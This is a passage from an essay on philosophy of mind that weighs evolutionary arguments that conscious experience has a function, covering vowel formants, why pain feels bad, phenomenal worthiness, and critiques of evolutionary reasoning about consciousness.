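| [i], as in *see* | 270 Hz | 2,290 Hz |
| [a], roughly as in *father* | 730 Hz | 1,090 Hz |
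| [u], as in *fool* | 300 Hz | 870 Hz |
| the vowel in *sit* | 390 Hz | 1,990 Hz |

The vowels in *see* and *sit* have similar formants and sound similar. [a], [i] and [u] are at the corners of the range that the human voice can produce, and they sound very different. Dessalles and Zalla base an evolutionary argument on this:

1. [a], [i] and [u] are acoustically far apart, which makes them easy to tell apart.
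2. They also *sound* very different.
3. In tasks like this, people rely entirely on felt differences. No two colours or sounds seem identical to people who can nevertheless tell them apart.
4. If experience were a by-product, there would be no reason to expect felt differences to match physical ones so well.
5. So experience itself helps people to tell things apart, and selection shaped it to do so.

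Dessalles and Zalla compare experience to birdsong. A long chain of causes leads from a bird's genes through its nerves and vocal organ to its song. Biologists usually say that selection shaped the song, because they can judge directly how well a song marks a territory, whereas the vocal organ is useful only because of the songs it produces. Similarly, Dessalles and Zalla think that selection shaped experience, and that the brain states behind it exist because experience is useful.

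They acknowledge that nobody doubts birdsong has effects, and that anyone can record a song, while experience is private. These differences seriously weaken the comparison. A biologist can play an artificial song through a loudspeaker and see how other birds respond, which separates the song's effects from those of the organ that normally produces it. But nobody can separate the sound of [i] from the brain activity that goes with it and see what the sound does by itself.

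Step 4 has a different problem. Suppose qualities have no effects, but a fixed law makes similar brain states produce similar qualities. The brain responds very differently to [a], [i] and [u], so they would sound very different whether or not how they sound helps anyone tell them apart. The match supports Dessalles and Zalla only to the extent that such a law is unlikely.

How strongly the match supports Dessalles and Zalla depends on how likely qualities are to follow an orderly law if they are by-products. To use invented figures, suppose the match has a 90 per cent chance of occurring if selection shaped experience. If qualities are by-products, suppose it has a 90 per cent chance under an orderly law but only a 1 per cent chance if qualities go with brain states haphazardly. Someone who thinks the law and the haphazard arrangement equally likely should give the match about a 45 per cent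 chance on the by-product view, so for them the evidence favours Dessalles and Zalla by only about 2 to 1. Someone who is sure that the law would be orderly should not count the match as evidence at all. For Rosenthal, who identifies qualities by what they let people tell apart, the match is true by definition.

Vowels are also an odd choice of example, because hearing is much older than speech. Languages may have adopted [a], [i] and [u] because human ears could already tell them apart easily.

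In their companion piece, Dessalles and Zalla go further and claim that, for each of the senses, the stimuli that are physically furthest apart seem the most dissimilar. If physical distance means difference in wavelength, this is false for colour. Red and violet light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but violet looks more like red than green does. If we instead measure distance by how differently the cells in the eye respond, any match would be between qualities and the nervous system, which is what a law connecting the two would produce.

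People with blindsight seem to contradict step 3, since they can tell things apart without reporting any experience of them. Dessalles and Zalla discuss such patients and apply the step only to "some discrimination tasks". Raffman's colour-matching experiment is a bigger problem for them, because people with normal sight apparently registered differences they did not notice. If Phillips is right, both groups may have had faint or unusual experiences they did not report, and step 3 could still be true.

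Even if step 3 had no exceptions, it would be weak evidence that felt qualities do anything. If one brain process produces both the felt difference and the ability to report it, the two will occur together even if the feeling has no effect. People would also rarely notice an exception in ordinary life, because someone who could distinguish two colours that looked the same to them would think they were guessing.

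### Why pain feels bad

The match between qualities and physical differences is one case of a wider puzzle, which philosophers call psychophysical harmony. Feelings seem to suit their functions. Pain, for example, is unpleasant, and people avoid what causes it. William James used this observation against epiphenomenalism in 1890. He noted that burns, hunger and suffocation are unpleasant, while food and rest are pleasant. James thought natural selection had arranged this, and that it could have done so only if feelings affected behaviour.

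Zietsch illustrates how unlikely it is that the fit is a coincidence. Take 13 situations that helped or threatened our ancestors, such as eating a rich meal or standing at the edge of a cliff. If each could equally well have felt pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, the chance that all 13 would feel the way they do is

(1/3)¹³ = 1 in 1,594,323.

Zietsch calls this a crude illustration. It treats the 13 feelings as independent, which they may not be. If everything people avoid activates one system in the brain, and everything they seek activates another, only two feelings need to be right. The chance of that is 1 in 9, which is much less surprising but still calls for explanation.

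James's own explanation is incomplete, because selection can explain why injuries produce whichever feeling makes an animal withdraw, but not why that feeling is unpleasant. If creatures were drawn towards whatever caused them agony, selection would have made food agonising to them, since those that found it agonising would have eaten more. Zietsch argues that neither dualism nor the identity theory explains why the feeling produced by injury is unpleasant. The identity theory implies that pain is some brain state, but nobody could have predicted from the theory that the state connected with injury would be the one that hurts.

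The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch proposes that feelings have powers of their own. In her view, pain makes people try to avoid it because of how it feels, and it could not feel that way without having that effect. Zietsch disagrees, partly because Zietsch often bites the inside of one cheek and likes the pain. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia also say they feel pain, but they do not mind it or try to escape it.

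On Zietsch's own account, sensations start out neither good nor bad. Babies avoid injury by instinct and learn to treat the sensation that comes with it as bad, much as an animal learns to fear a light that comes on before an electric shock. Colours have no regular connection with harm or benefit, so most stay neutral. Zietsch uses a thought experiment to separate a sensation from its badness. Pressing a fingernail into one's palm is hardly unpleasant, but the same sensation in one's eyeball, with no known cause, would be alarming.

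Zietsch thinks learning could also explain some of the structure of experience. Notes seem to run from low to high, while hues seem to have no such order. Selection might have produced the order of notes, because low sounds tend to come from large and possibly dangerous things. But children could also learn it by controlling their own voices and hearing what large and small objects sound like. If so, the fact that a set of qualities is well organised does not show that selection produced the organisation.

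This account would suit the labelling hypothesis quite well, because a sensation with no value of its own is like a perceptual label, and learning then gives it a value. The account also requires sensations to affect what people learn, so Zietsch regards it as incompatible with epiphenomenalism. But the brain could form the same associations with an unfelt signal, so the functional objection remains.

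The account is also unlikely to solve the puzzle. Zietsch thinks that to find a sensation unpleasant is just to interpret it as bad, and that this interpretation is an unconscious process that affects how the whole experience feels. That leaves open why interpreting something as bad makes it feel worse and not better. Another difficulty is that newborn babies already seem to like sweet tastes and dislike bitter ones. Zietsch cites evidence that associative learning begins before birth, but few babies have had enough exposure to poison by then to learn to dislike bitter tastes. Zietsch would have to say that these early reactions are instincts, and that the corresponding feelings come later.

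### Experiences worth having

Some psychologists instead ask what people do because of their feelings. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* recalls Daniel Dennett's complaint that others had neglected to ask "then what happens?" after a mental event becomes conscious. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry answer that people care about their experiences and act to have some and avoid others. They call this the phenomenal worthiness hypothesis.

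Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry compare eating a hospital meal with receiving the same nutrients through a drip. The body gets what it needs either way, but eating has a further value that depends on tasting the food. This kind of value can conflict with survival, as when people parachute off cliffs for the thrill. It also lets people compare very different things, such as an evening with friends and an evening with a book. They think every experience has some value of this kind, even the sight of a teapot, though it may be close to zero.

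As evidence, Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry cite a study in which people's brain activity reflected how much they liked faces, houses and paintings, even while they were judging the age of what they saw. But the people consciously saw all the pictures, so the study leaves open whether an unseen picture would have the same effect. They also mention T.N., the blindsight patient who avoided obstacles in a corridor but still needed a guide in everyday life, even after researchers told him what he could do. They conclude that without conscious experience he lacked the will to use his ability. However, walking down a busy street requires much more information than walking down a corridor, so he may have been sensible to want a guide.

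They also appeal to a thought experiment by the philosopher Charles Siewert, who asks whether people would agree to become zombies in return for a large reward. Most would presumably refuse. This is good evidence that people value experience, but not that experience has effects, because a zombie who thought it was conscious would refuse too.

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry concede that unconscious systems can also assign values, and that their hypothesis gives no satisfactory role to experiences such as chronic pain. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) develops the hypothesis by proposing that feelings evolved in two stages. In the first, they served as signals. An animal cannot measure its own chances of survival and reproduction, but its thirst becomes more unpleasant the longer it goes without water. In the second, feelings helped animals to learn and make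 compromises, as when rats put up with cold to get tastier food.

Moncoucy and colleagues rely on experiments by Skora and colleagues to argue that feeling plays a role in learning. In these experiments, people did not learn which shapes to respond to for a reward if they were not aware of the shapes. As with blindsight, the problem is that people may have lacked information about the shapes as well as experience of them.

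In the second stage, feelings became targets. Sweetness originally indicated useful energy, but people now seek it for its own sake, even when sugar harms them. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law in economics, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They admit that unconscious signals could have served the same function in the first stage, so their case against epiphenomenalism depends on the second. They argue that people who eat a cake want the pleasure and are not trying to stimulate their opioid receptors.

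But a target does not have to cause anything. Explorers went into the jungle because they believed in the golden city of El Dorado, which did not exist. Similarly, a person's belief that cake will be enjoyable could send them to the bakery even if the enjoyment had no effects. Past enjoyment may have caused the belief, but then it worked as a signal, and Moncoucy and colleagues accept that a signal could be unconscious.

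Like Dessalles and Zalla's value labels, the values in these proposals range from bad to good and allow comparisons between unlike things. But a value label is useful because of what it indicates, such as the risk of another burn. Phenomenal worthiness, by contrast, explains how she might prefer tea from the red mug to the same tea from the pinker one just because she enjoys looking at the red mug. That enjoyment may not indicate which mug is safer, and a label that people pursue for its own sake can become misleading, as sweetness has.

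Neither proposal gives much support to perceptual labels. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry say that value does not depend on detail, since an all-blue painting can be very valuable to someone looking at it.

### What evolutionary reasoning can establish

Even if selection favoured values that guide behaviour, it may not have favoured the feelings that go with them. In *Consciousness at sea*, Mikhalevich (2025) argues that many evolutionary accounts of consciousness, including phenomenal worthiness, are really accounts of valence. Valence might be the adaptation, with consciousness as its by-product.

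Slugs and snails may have value labels that they do not feel. Mikhalevich describes a circuit in their nervous systems that marks sensory input as rewarding or aversive, directs the animal towards or away from the source, and strengthens its memory of the event. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who have also written about the circuit, suspect that it has too few neurons to produce feelings.

Some philosophers hold that valence is itself a felt pleasantness or unpleasantness, so no animal can have it without feeling it. Others hold that valence represents how good or bad something is, and that it may be unconscious. Mikhalevich shows that even the first view does not guarantee that feeling is an adaptation. Suppose that all feathers were blue because of some quirk in how they grow. Every wing would then be blue, but birds would fly just as well with feathers of another colour, so selection for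 flight would not be selection for blueness. A supporter of value labels would similarly have to show that the labels work better because animals feel them. Thinking about evolution therefore leaves the functional objection unanswered.

In *How to Live in the Moment*, De Weerd and Dung (2025) worry more generally about using evolution as the main evidence for a theory of consciousness. Their targets include Walter Veit, who holds that animals became conscious during the Cambrian explosion, about 540 to 520 million years ago. As their bodies and behaviour grew more complicated, animals had to choose between many competing actions, and Veit thinks pleasant and unpleasant feelings gave them a common scale for comparing those actions.

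De Weerd and Dung warn that such reasoning easily becomes circular. Suppose someone infers from the labelling hypothesis that consciousness began when animals started learning about particular kinds of food. They cannot then count that date as support for the hypothesis without independent evidence for it. Fossils may help to show when animals acquired eyes or complex behaviour, but not when they began to feel anything.

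De Weerd and Dung allow that evolution can be used to think of hypotheses, as Dessalles and Zalla did when they considered what a frog would need in order to learn about flies. But they think the main evidence for or against those hypotheses has to come from humans and other animals alive today. An experiment might show whether people rely on the look of a memory when they decide where it came from. If they do, felt qualities could be working as labels now, whatever they did for the first animals that had them.
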